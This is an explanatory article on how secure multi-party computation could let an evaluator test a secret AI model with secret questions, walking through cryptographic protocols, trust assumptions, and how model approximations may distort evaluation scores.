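# Secure multi-party computation for evaluating AI systems, and the hardware limits on it

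## What problem would secure multi-party computation solve in AI evaluation?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result. The field dates from the early 1980s, when the first proposed applications were secret voting and private database queries. Researchers have since applied it to AI evaluation, where an outside evaluator wants to test a model that the developer will not hand over, using questions that the evaluator does not want the developer to see.

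Suppose a company has trained a large language model and keeps its weights secret. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A government institute has written several hundred questions about dangerous biology, and the correct answers might help someone build a weapon. The institute wants to know how many of the questions the model answers correctly.

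Similar evaluations already happen. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, spent about a week testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter on OpenAI's interface turned off. One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses, and the newer version scored 52%, above every human expert who had taken it. Such questions can themselves be hazardous. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test leaves out a small portion of virology material that its makers judged too dangerous to include. An institute that wants to test models on that material has to decide who may see it.

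### What each side risks today

The simplest arrangement is for the institute to use the developer's API, the interface through which customers send prompts to the model over the internet. The weights stay on the developer's machines, but the developer receives the questions in plain text. In *TRUCE*, a study of private benchmarking, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out that the owner of the questions must then trust the developer not to train on them.

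That trust can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of published evaluations in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used the models through services whose terms did not rule out training on their conversations. In total, the papers may have leaked 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. A developer that wants to keep such items out of its training data will find it hard to recognise them among everything else its users type.

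Once test items enter the training data, a score partly measures recall. Researchers call this benchmark contamination, and its effect can be large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from the text-prediction stage of training) by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test sets, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, together with the reference solutions and, in one case, a typing error from the original. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but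 it lowered the average of DeepSeek's base model by only 1.5 points.

HumanEval is public, so this result shows how exposure affects a score but gives little evidence of how often secret questions leak. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even benchmarks with restricted access may reach training data indirectly, through aggregated datasets, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or continued pretraining.

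The usual remedy is a contract. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, requires model providers to agree not to retain any data. It still calls the questions it uses on commercial models "semi-private", because it acknowledges that tasks sent to outside APIs may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. A contract also works only if the developer will sign it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to expose its private tests, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists scores for the model, so the two organisations presumably reached an agreement. For an institute whose questions are dangerous to read, letting a developer keep them for 30 days would be a security problem as well as a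 threat to the score.

The developer could instead give the weights to the institute. The questions would then stay with the institute, but the developer would risk a leak of the weights, and a leaked copy can't be recalled. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such audits, has little faith in confidentiality agreements. Its staff argue in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that it is almost impossible to enforce what people do with information once they have it. The developer also has to trust the institute to run the test correctly, because the developer sees only the score.

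A third party could run the test, but it would hold both the weights and the questions in readable form. OpenMined considers such intermediaries nearly impractical, because an organisation that knows both sides' business well enough to look after their material usually works in that business and so has a conflict of interest. In this case, the third party would also need clearance to see the biology questions and security strong enough to protect weights that rivals and foreign states would like to steal.

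Developers describe the dilemma similarly. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present it as a choice between evaluators handing over their prompts and developers handing over their weights. Google DeepMind's pilot avoided this choice by using secure hardware. Before that pilot, one side had to take the risk of disclosure in every evaluation, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, call the alternative "mutual secrecy". They add that it could have a commercial benefit, because private auditing firms could treat their prompts as intellectual property if developers couldn't read them.

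Mutual secrecy would not by itself make a score trustworthy. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which remedies fail against it, and conclude that a private test set prevents only training on the test items. The model may still have been trained on the journal articles the institute used to write its questions. Its training data may also have included a discovery that a question asks it to predict, or so many similar questions that it can follow the template without reasoning. An AI agent with web access can look up answers during the test. In biology, the journal articles are probably the biggest concern, because most of what an examiner can ask about is based on published work.

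### The imaginary referee

Now imagine a referee whom both sides trust completely. The developer gives the referee the weights, *w*. The institute gives the referee its questions, x₁ to xₜ, and the correct answers, l₁ to lₜ. The referee runs the model M on each question and sets zᵢ = 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ and zᵢ = 0 if not. It then announces the accuracy,

(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t,

and forgets everything else. The parties can agree beforehand that only the institute hears the number.

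No such referee exists, but cryptographers define security by comparison with one. An MPC protocol replaces the referee with messages between the parties' own machines. It is secure if taking part gives nobody more power to spy or cheat than they would have had with the referee. For secrecy, this means that a party could have produced everything it sees during the protocol, or something indistinguishable from it, from its own input and the announced result. In *Secure Computation*, Micali and Rogaway (1991) required that the players obtain the right value (correctness) and that each player's contribution stay protected (privacy), even while a powerful adversary tries to disrupt the work.

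Like a referee, an MPC protocol can only work with what the parties supply. If the developer supplies a weaker model than the one it sells, the protocol scores the weaker model. The result also reveals information. A test with one question reveals whether the model got that question right, and an institute that sees full answers to thousands of carefully chosen inputs can learn something about the model, just as an API customer can.

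### From two millionaires to any function

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. In one of his solutions, Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, where *i* and *j* are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it with Alice's public key, subtracts j − 1 from the result and sends her that.
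2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The *j*-th result is Bob's *x*, but all ten look random to her, so she cannot tell which it is.
3. She reduces the ten results modulo a prime, leaves the first *i* of them alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
4. Bob looks at the *j*-th entry. If it still matches his *x*, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it does not, she has less. He tells her the answer.

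Bob learns nothing from the other nine entries, because he does not know what they were before Alice did or did not add 1.

This method becomes impractical for large ranges, since the list grows with the number of possible fortunes. Yao therefore also considered the general problem, in which any number of people want to compute a function of their private numbers. For two parties and a yes-or-no result, he proved that a protocol exists whose communication grows in proportion to the size of the function's Boolean circuit, meaning the number of elementary logic steps it takes. Yao did further work on the two-party case in 1986, and in 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a general protocol for larger groups. The work of that decade established that parties can compute any computable function in this way, including a language model. But the circuit for a language model is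 enormous, and the theory left open how much computation and communication it would require in practice.

### Who might cheat, and with whom

Every MPC guarantee depends on an assumption about how the participants behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. For example, a semi-honest developer would run the agreed software, then search its logs for traces of the biology questions. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A malicious developer could alter the software so that the institute's replies revealed the questions or the score came out lower.

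Rajore and colleagues report that the most efficient current systems typically assume semi-honest behaviour, which gives a weaker guarantee. For example, garbled circuits, a two-party method that goes back to Yao, disguise the inputs and outputs of every logic gate in a circuit, but Snyder notes that the basic protocol is secure only as long as neither party deviates from it. Other protocols don't need this assumption, but Yao observed in 1982 that no protocol can stop a participant from acting as if it had a different input. The most a protocol can do is make this the only way to cheat.

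Assuming that the developer is semi-honest is in tension with the purpose of an outside evaluation, which exists partly so that the public doesn't have to take the developer's word. But a company that has signed an agreement with a government has a lot to lose if someone catches it using altered software. The assumption is easier to accept if the institute has some way to check for this, and harder to accept if the score could block a product worth billions.

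Protocols also differ in how many machines they use. In a two-party setting, only the developer and the institute take part, and each runs one machine. Many faster protocols add a third machine. They split numbers into secret shares, which are random-looking pieces that reveal nothing individually but give back the original number when enough of them are combined. For example, 7 can be split into the shares 52 and 55, because their sum, 107, equals 7 modulo 100. In some designs, three servers hold shares of both the weights and the questions. In others, the third machine is a dealer, which hands out correlated random material before the computation and never receives the inputs.

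These designs are secure only if the organisations running the machines do not collude. In a typical three-server protocol, any two servers that pool their shares can reconstruct both the weights and the questions. A dealer that colludes with the developer can expose the questions, and one that colludes with the institute can expose the weights. The developer and the institute must therefore still place some trust in a third party, though less than if it could read either secret alone. Yao showed that security can in principle survive collusion among all participants but one. But the network traffic in his construction grows with the product of the numbers of possible inputs, which rules it out for anything the size of a neural network.

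### What stays visible

Leakage is anything a party learns beyond the agreed result and what follows from it. MPC systems usually assume, as Rajore and colleagues explain, that all participants know the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, from the start and that only the weights are secret. They assume this because both machines have to carry out the same sequence of steps, which depends on the architecture. Sharing the architecture is a real concession for a leading developer, because many companies treat the architecture of their best models as a trade secret.

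The developer can usually also see the number of queries and the length of each one, since longer questions produce larger messages. A developer that counts 300 queries of about 100 tokens each learns the size and rough format of the test but not its subject. The institute can hide this information by padding all questions to the same length and adding dummy queries, but doing so requires extra computation.

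Other tools cover parts of the same ground:

- An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. Its hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code is running. An enclave can hide the architecture along with the weights and the questions, provided that both sides trust the chip.
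- Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The developer could run its model on encrypted questions and return encrypted answers that only the institute can read, with little communication but very heavy computation. HE alone does not show that the developer used the right model.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without disclosing them. The developer normally needs to see the question in order to make the proof, so this tool protects the weights and leaves the test exposed.

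### What the protocol has to compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, so an MPC protocol for evaluating one has to reproduce a transformer's computation. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. One complete run of the model on an input is called a forward pass.

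Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the model multiplies the vectors by large tables of weights. Each layer has an attention step, which compares a token's vector with those of the tokens before it and gives each comparison a score *s*. A function called softmax turns the *n* scores into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(sᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

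The fractions set how much each earlier token contributes to the updated vector. The vector then goes through more matrix multiplications. Between them, the model applies an activation function, a simple curve that acts on each number separately. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Normalisation steps, which involve dividing by a square root, keep the vectors at a steady scale.

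Each forward pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and begins the next pass. Answering a multiple-choice question can therefore take a single pass, while a 500-token answer takes 500 passes that must run one after another.

On an ordinary chip, matrix multiplication makes up most of the work, and softmax, activation functions and normalisation add comparatively little arithmetic. Under MPC, these other operations take up a larger share of the work. MPC splits each number into secret shares so that no single machine can read it, and addition and multiplication are easier to do on those shares than exponentials, comparisons, divisions and square roots.

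## How can two parties run a neural network that neither can see in full?

The developer and the institute can run the model together by splitting every number in the computation into two shares and working only on the shares. The developer knows its weights and the institute knows its questions, but neither sees the other's input or the values the model computes along the way.

### Splitting and adding numbers

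The simplest scheme is additive sharing. It does all arithmetic modulo 2ⁿ, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach 2ⁿ. Many systems use n = 64, which suits ordinary processors. With n = 8, numbers wrap at 256 and the steps are easy to follow by hand.

Suppose one of the developer's weights is x = 7. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 200, and keeps it as its share. It sends the institute 63, because 200 + 63 = 263, which wraps to 7. The institute splits a number from its question, y = 5, into 90 for the developer and 171 for itself. The 63 reveals nothing about the weight, because each possible weight matches exactly one value of the developer's share, and all those values are equally likely.

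To add x and y, each party adds the two shares it holds. The developer gets 200 + 90 = 290, which wraps to 34, and the institute gets 63 + 171 = 234. These are shares of the right answer, since 34 + 234 = 268 wraps to 12. The parties can do this without exchanging messages. They can also multiply a shared number by a public one this way, as each multiplies its own share by the public number.

Neural networks also use fractions and negative numbers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each number by 2ᶠ and rounds the result to a whole number, where f is the number of binary digits kept after the point. With f = 2, the number 1.5 becomes 6 and 2.5 becomes 10. The upper half of the range stands for negative numbers, so −6 becomes 250. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a system that can run the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B under MPC, used 64-bit numbers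 with f = 18 for most of its models and 128-bit numbers with f = 26 for two of them.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplication is harder because the product of two shared numbers, (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁), contains the cross terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀. Each cross term multiplies a number that only the developer holds by one that only the institute holds.

In 1991 Donald Beaver found a way around this that most systems still use. Before the computation starts, the parties obtain shares of three numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. Neither party knows any of the three. They can use this "Beaver triple" to multiply x and y as follows.

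1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. It sends both results to the other party.
2. Both parties add up the pieces and learn ε = x − a and δ = y − b.
3. Each party computes its share of c, plus ε times its share of b, plus δ times its share of a. One party, here the developer, also adds εδ.

The results are shares of the product, because

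xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = ab + εb + δa + εδ = c + εb + δa + εδ.

Here is an example with the same x and y as before:

| | Value | Developer's share | Institute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 200 | 63 |
| y | 5 | 90 | 171 |
| a | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| b | 30 | 200 | 86 |
| c = ab | 184 | 10 | 174 |

The product of 100 and 30 is 3,000, which wraps to 184. The developer sends 160 and 146, and the institute sends 3 and 85, so both learn ε = 163 and δ = 231. The developer then computes 10 + 163 × 200 + 231 × 40 + 163 × 231, which wraps to 143. The institute computes 174 + 163 × 86 + 231 × 60, which wraps to 148. The two shares add up to 291, which wraps to 35, the product of 7 and 5.

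For each multiplication, each party sends two numbers. Both can send at the same time, so the exchange takes one round. Opening ε and δ is safe because a and b are uniformly random and hide x and y completely. But the parties must never use a triple for two unrelated products. If they masked both x and x′ with the same a, they could subtract one opened value from the other and learn x − x′.

The triples don't depend on the inputs, so the parties can collect them in the offline phase. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a software framework in which a trusted third party, the dealer, supplies them. The dealer must not collude with anyone, because a developer that learned b from the dealer could compute y = δ + b and read the question.

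The parties can also make triples without a dealer, and *SecureML*, by Mohassel and Zhang, describes two methods. In one, the institute encrypts its share of b with homomorphic encryption (HE) and sends it to the developer. The developer multiplies the encrypted share by its own share of a, adds a random mask and sends the result back. The institute decrypts the result to get one share of the cross term, and the developer derives the other from the mask. They compute the second cross term the same way, with the roles swapped. The other method uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages without learning the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver got. Both methods need much more computation or communication than using a dealer, which is why so many fast systems assume there is one.

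### From one product to a whole layer

A language model multiplies large matrices, and using a separate triple for every pair of numbers would make the parties send more data than necessary. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, each represented by 1,000 numbers, and the model multiplies them by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of weights. This takes 100 million multiplications, so with separate triples each party would send 200 million numbers.

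Mohassel and Zhang instead use random matrices U and V together with their product Z = UV. The parties open X − U and W − V, where X holds the token vectors and W the weights, and apply the same formula as before. Each number in X now has a single mask, however many weights it is multiplied by. Each party sends 100,000 numbers for X and a million for W, and the whole product still takes one round. Mohassel and Zhang also noticed that a matrix used in many products needs only one mask and one exchange. The weights stay the same between questions in an evaluation, so the parties could open W − V once and then each send only 100,000 numbers per question for this product.

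The model's first step, which looks up a vector for each token in a table, can also be done as a matrix product. Each token becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 at its position in the vocabulary, and multiplying this list by the table gives the token's vector. In some systems, the institute prepares the list itself. Dong and colleagues instead build it under MPC, by comparing the secret token number with every entry in the vocabulary, so that standard model code runs unchanged.

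The parties also have to scale every fixed-point product back down. With f = 2, 1.5 × 2.5 becomes 6 × 10 = 60, but the correct answer, 3.75, is encoded as 15. The parties need to divide by 4, but they can't simply divide each share. If the shares of 60 are 200 and 116, dividing them gives 50 and 29, which add up to 79 instead of 15. The original shares add up to 316, which wraps at 256 to give 60, but 79 is too small to wrap.

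Mohassel and Zhang solve the problem without any messages between the parties by having the second party treat its share as a negative number. Modulo 256, 116 is the same as −140, and −140 / 4 = −35. Adding the first party's 50 gives 15, which is correct. The method fails if the shares add up without wrapping around. For example, 20 and 40 are also valid shares of 60, but they give 5 − 54 = −49. The failure rate here is about 24%. With 64-bit numbers and values below 2³², it is at most 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion. When the method doesn't fail, the result is off by at most one in the last binary digit.

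In Mohassel and Zhang's experiments, models trained this way were as accurate as models trained normally, but the models were small. A large language model has to rescale more than a million numbers for every token, so an evaluation of many thousands of tokens could well include a few failures, each of which makes one number meaningless. Failures become much more common as parties are added, so Knott and colleagues compute the number of wraps under MPC when there are more than two parties.

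This kind of probabilistic truncation is widespread. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) lists CrypTen and several other platforms that use it. It may also be less safe than its users assumed. *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reported a hidden security issue in many protocols that use it. An institute that plans to rely on such a system should ask which truncation method it uses.

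### Why the other operations are harder

To apply the activation function ReLU, the parties need to know whether a shared number is negative, and neither can tell from its own share. If the developer holds 200, the number is 7 when the institute holds 63, but 250, which stands for −6, when the institute holds 50. The sign depends on the sum of the two shares, including every carry from one digit to the next.

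The parties can't learn the sign either, because it would reveal something about the question or the weights. They have to compute it as a secret-shared bit s and multiply by s. For the same reason, a program under MPC can't skip the branch it doesn't need. To choose between x and y, the parties compute both and then calculate sx + (1 − s)y.

Softmax combines three hard operations. The usual procedure first finds the largest score and subtracts it from all the others, so that the exponentials don't overflow. For n scores this takes a knockout tournament of comparisons, with log₂ n stages that must run in order. Then come the exponentials. Knott and colleagues approximate them with

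exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵗ)^(2ᵗ),

which takes t squarings in a row, and each squaring costs a round. Finally, the parties divide by the sum of the exponentials. They compute the reciprocal of a number d with Newton's method, which starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y(2 − dy). If d = 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next values are 0.24 and 0.2496, which quickly approach 0.25.

Newton's method converges quickly only if the first guess is good, which is hard to ensure when nobody can see d. This is a serious problem for normalisation, which needs the reciprocal of a square root. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) found that the inputs to this step in Llama2-7B range from about 10⁻⁵ to 10³. CrypTen's default of three iterations is accurate only for inputs between 0.1 and 145.6, so they had to use 11 to get precise results.

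These operations therefore take up most of the time and network traffic. *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues) measured GPT-2, a small language model, under two-party and three-party protocols and found that attention accounted for most of both, mainly because of softmax. Attention's share grows with the length of the text.

### Converting shares to bits

One remedy is to switch to binary sharing for the hard steps. The parties split each bit into two shares whose XOR is the original bit (XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same). XOR works like addition, so the parties can compute it locally. AND works like multiplication, so it needs a round of messages and a binary version of the Beaver triple.

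To find the sign of a shared number, the parties convert it from arithmetic to binary shares. Each party first splits the bits of its own arithmetic share into two binary shares, one for each party. They then add the two arithmetic shares under MPC, using a circuit of XOR and AND gates like the adder in a processor. They need the AND gates to compute the carries. If the arithmetic shares are 200 (11001000 in binary) and 63 (00111111), XOR alone would give 11110111, whose leading 1 indicates a negative number. With the carries, the sum is 00000111, or 7.

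A simple adder passes carries along one bit at a time, so it would need about 64 rounds for a 64-bit number. CrypTen normally uses a "carry-lookahead" adder, which combines carries in a tree and needs about log₂ 64 = 6 rounds when there are two parties. The first bit of the result is the sign.

The parties then have to turn this bit, b, back into an arithmetic share so that they can multiply with it. For this they need a random bit r that they hold in both forms. They open z = b XOR r, which reveals nothing because r is random, and compute

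b = r + z − 2zr

on their arithmetic shares of r. If z = 0, this gives b = r, and if z = 1, it gives b = 1 − r. The conversion takes one round, and so does the final multiplication. One ReLU therefore takes about eight rounds, compared with one for a matrix product of any size. Many ReLUs can run side by side in the same eight rounds, but steps that depend on each other can't. Finding the largest of 512 attention scores takes nine stages of comparisons, or about 72 rounds, before the parties have computed a single exponential.

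The parties can speed up the conversion between arithmetic and binary shares by preparing better random material offline. *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits* (Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues) introduced edaBits, which are random numbers that the parties hold both as arithmetic shares and as shared bits. They speed up truncation and comparison. Adding a third computing party also reduces traffic. *ALKAID* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) notes that each party then sends only one bit per AND gate, although the number of rounds remains a significant problem on slow networks.

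### Function secret sharing

The other main remedy, function secret sharing (FSS), avoids most of these rounds. A dealer splits the function that the parties want to apply to a number, rather than only the number itself.

Take numbers modulo 8, where 4 to 7 stand for −4 to −1, and suppose the parties want to know whether a shared number x is negative. In the offline phase, the dealer picks a random mask r, say 5, and gives each party a share of it. It also writes down a table with the right answer for every possible value of x + r:

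| x + r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x negative? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Institute's key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The developer's key is a row of random bits. The institute's key is the XOR of this row and the answers, so it looks random too. In the online phase, each party adds its share of r to its share of x and sends the result to the other. If x = 6, which stands for −2, and r = 5, the sum is 11, which wraps to 3, so both parties learn 3. This reveals nothing about x, because r is random and neither party knows it. Each party then looks up position 3 in its own key. The developer finds 1 and the institute finds 0. Since 1 XOR 0 = 1, x is negative, but neither party knows this because each holds only its own bit.

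A complete table for 64-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ entries, so real FSS schemes compress it. The 1s in the answer row form a single block, and the mask only determines where the block begins. A compressed key encodes the block's edges, and its size grows roughly with the number of bits in x rather than the number of entries. The parties expand the parts they need locally.

The same idea also works for smooth functions. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) divides a function's input range into intervals and approximates the function in each one with a simple polynomial. The parties open x + r, and one set of keys gives them shares of the polynomial's coefficients for the interval that contains x. They then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples. A ReLU, whose coefficient of x is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for the rest, would take about two rounds this way instead of eight.

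FSS adds work in the offline phase. Each mask and key can be used only once, because two numbers with the same mask would reveal their difference. The dealer therefore has to create and deliver fresh keys for every activation in every forward pass. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) point out in *Beyond Latency* that earlier work commonly reported only the online overhead and assumed that enough keys were already in place.

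As with Beaver triples, the dealer must not collude with either party, because anyone who knows the masks can subtract them from the opened values. Two parties can in principle use another MPC protocol to generate FSS keys without a dealer, but this adds a lot of work. Ma and colleagues assume a dealer. They also treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, because they aim to protect a customer's prompt. Their method also works with secret weights, but an institute should check that a published result covers this case before applying it to a proprietary model.

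### Garbled circuits, three servers and homomorphic encryption

Garbled circuits need neither a dealer nor many rounds. One party, say the developer, writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random strings for every wire, one to represent 0 and one to represent 1. For each gate, it prepares an encrypted table that lets someone holding one string for each of the gate's inputs decrypt the matching string for its output. The developer sends the institute these tables and the strings for the developer's input bits. The institute gets the strings for its own input bits through oblivious transfer, so the developer doesn't learn which ones the institute took. The institute then works through the circuit gate by gate until it reaches the output, seeing only one string per wire, which doesn't reveal the bit it represents.

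Garbled circuits are inefficient for arithmetic. Multiplying two ℓ-bit numbers takes on the order of ℓ² gates, or thousands for a 64-bit product, and a large model needs billions of products per token. Mohassel and Zhang therefore used additive shares for the multiplications and small garbled circuits for the activation functions.

Three-party replicated sharing makes multiplication much cheaper by adding a third computing server. It splits x into three shares, x₀ + x₁ + x₂, and gives each server two of them: server 0 gets x₀ and x₁, server 1 gets x₁ and x₂, and server 2 gets x₂ and x₀. The product xy has nine terms of the form xᵢyⱼ, and for each of them some server holds both factors. Server 0, for example, computes

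z₀ = x₀y₀ + x₁y₀ + x₀y₁,

and the other two servers cover the remaining six terms in the same way. Each server then adds a random number to its result, chosen so that the three random numbers cancel out, and sends it to one neighbour. This restores the pattern in which each server holds two shares. A multiplication costs one number per server and one round, with no triple and no dealer. For a long sum of products, the servers can add up their terms before sending anything.

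The drawback is that the method is secure only if no two of the servers collude. In *PUMA*, Dong and colleagues suggest using different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and consider it reasonable to assume that big vendors won't collude. That assumption is less safe for AI evaluation, because Google develops leading models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in companies that do. An institute might prefer to run one server itself and have the developer and an independent body run the others, although it would then have to trust the independent body not to collude with the developer.

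Hybrid systems use HE for the matrix products and MPC for everything else. The developer knows the weights, so only the institute's share of the token vectors needs protection. The institute encrypts its share and sends it to the developer, who multiplies it by the weights without decrypting it, adds a random mask and returns the result. After the institute decrypts this result, the two parties again hold additive shares and can continue with a comparison or a softmax. This requires no dealer and less traffic for the matrix products, but much more computation.

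HE can also handle the whole model, but it only allows additions and multiplications, so every other function has to be replaced with a polynomial. Finding the maximum for softmax takes so much computation that NEXUS, an HE system that Huang and colleagues tested, uses a constant instead. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems for running transformers privately, including 24 based on MPC, 17 based on HE and 19 hybrids.

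The methods differ in whom the developer and the institute have to trust, even if everyone follows the protocol:

| Method | Who computes | Who must not collude | Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive shares, converted to bits for comparisons | Developer and institute | The dealer with either party | Common, but avoidable at extra cost |
| Function secret sharing | Developer and institute | The dealer with either party | Usually assumed |
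| Garbled circuits | Developer and institute | Nobody else takes part | No |
| Replicated sharing | Three servers | Any two servers | No |
| HE for matrix products, MPC for the rest | Developer and institute | Nobody else takes part | No |

In many published two-party systems, customers send shares to two outside servers, which must not collude. If the developer and the institute run the two machines themselves, collusion is not a problem, because each would only be giving away its own secrets.

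### Changing the model to suit the protocol

Designers often find it easier to change the model than to improve the cryptography. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 40 approximate some of the model's functions, 14 modify the model itself, and only 7 compute it exactly. In 17 of the systems, the reported improvement came mainly from a lighter workload or a changed model.

The mildest changes replace a function with a close approximation. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, is nearly 0 for inputs below −4 and nearly equal to its input above 3. Dong and colleagues use 0 and the input itself in those two ranges and fit two polynomials in between, one from −4 to −1.95 and one from −1.95 to 3, with an average error below 0.003. For softmax, they set the exponential to zero below −14 and otherwise approximate it with five squarings. They also compute one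 reciprocal for each row of scores and multiply by it instead of dividing every score separately.

With these approximations, the BERT-type models tested scored within 0.011 of the originals on three language-understanding tests, where 1 is a perfect score. Each test used a random sample of 100 items, though, so small differences in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other changes go further, such as SecureML's replacement of each exponential in softmax with a ReLU, which gives ReLU(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the ReLUs. MPCFormer, from 2023, replaced GELU with the quadratic 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5. A trained language model works poorly after such a substitution, so its developer has to retrain it. Zhao and Fang write that this raises doubts about the new model's validity and quality, and that MPCFormer and a similar system mostly report losses of 1 to 2% even after retraining.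 When Dong and colleagues followed MPCFormer in replacing BERT's normalisation step with a simpler one, but did not retrain the model, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, where 0 is no better than chance.

A third approach reduces how many earlier tokens the model has to process. A language model generating an answer stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in an attention cache and compares each new token with all of them. Zeng and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B could permanently discard almost 60% of the tokens in a long prompt and still perform about as well. Of the remaining tokens, fewer than 20% mattered at any one step.

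Choosing those tokens is much slower on shares than on an ordinary computer. The parties have to rank secret scores, which takes many comparisons, and then fetch entries from secret positions, which takes an equality test for every position. When Zeng and colleagues applied an existing selection method directly, it added more work than it saved. Their system, MPCache, groups neighbouring tokens into clusters, estimates each cluster's relevance with a simple weighted sum, and reuses the selection in the next layer. This made generation up to twice as fast, but the model now ignores most of its input at each step. If a biology question depends on one detail in a long laboratory protocol, an evaluator would want to know that the model still uses that detail.

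Zhao and Fang change the input rather than the weights. They noticed that the extreme values in Llama2-7B's normalisation steps appear where certain tokens first occur, such as a full stop, a line break or the beginning-of-text marker. Their system, SOAL, puts eight such tokens in front of every prompt. The extreme values then occur only at these positions, and the developer can compute them once in advance. The other values fall in a much narrower range, so two Newton iterations are enough where CrypTen needed 11. SOAL also avoids the long search for the largest attention score by checking only four positions, where the maximum lies more than 90% of the time. This works because softmax gives the same result whichever number is subtracted from all the scores, as long as nothing overflows.

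Under SOAL, Llama2-7B's scores on five standard tests changed by −0.4 to +0.6 percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 0.5% for Llama2-7B but by more than 3% for GPT-2.

### Is it still the model under test?

A company that wants to offer private chat may accept a loss of one or two points. An evaluator has to be more careful, because it wants to draw conclusions about the model the developer will actually release. On a test with 322 questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, one or two points amount to three to six answers, which could decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

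Average scores can also hide changes in behaviour. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before. Long answers are more sensitive to small numerical errors than multiple-choice ones, because an error can change one token, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. Safety evaluations often test for rare behaviour, such as an occasional failure to refuse a dangerous request, and the accuracy tests above give little evidence about that.

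Retraining is the biggest concern because it gives the model different weights, produced specifically for the evaluation. It could weaken a dangerous capability by accident, and it would give a dishonest developer an excuse for submitting a weaker model. An institute would be safer insisting on the original weights and accepting only numerical approximations, even if the evaluation then takes longer.

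The institute can also test the approximations directly. It could send harmless questions, similar in length and difficulty to its secret ones, to the released model through the ordinary API, then run the same questions under MPC and compare the answers. Both runs would need to pick the most likely token each time, since random sampling would itself produce differences. If the answers nearly always match, the institute has good reason to think that the score on its secret questions also applies to the original model.

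## What has been evaluated with it so far?

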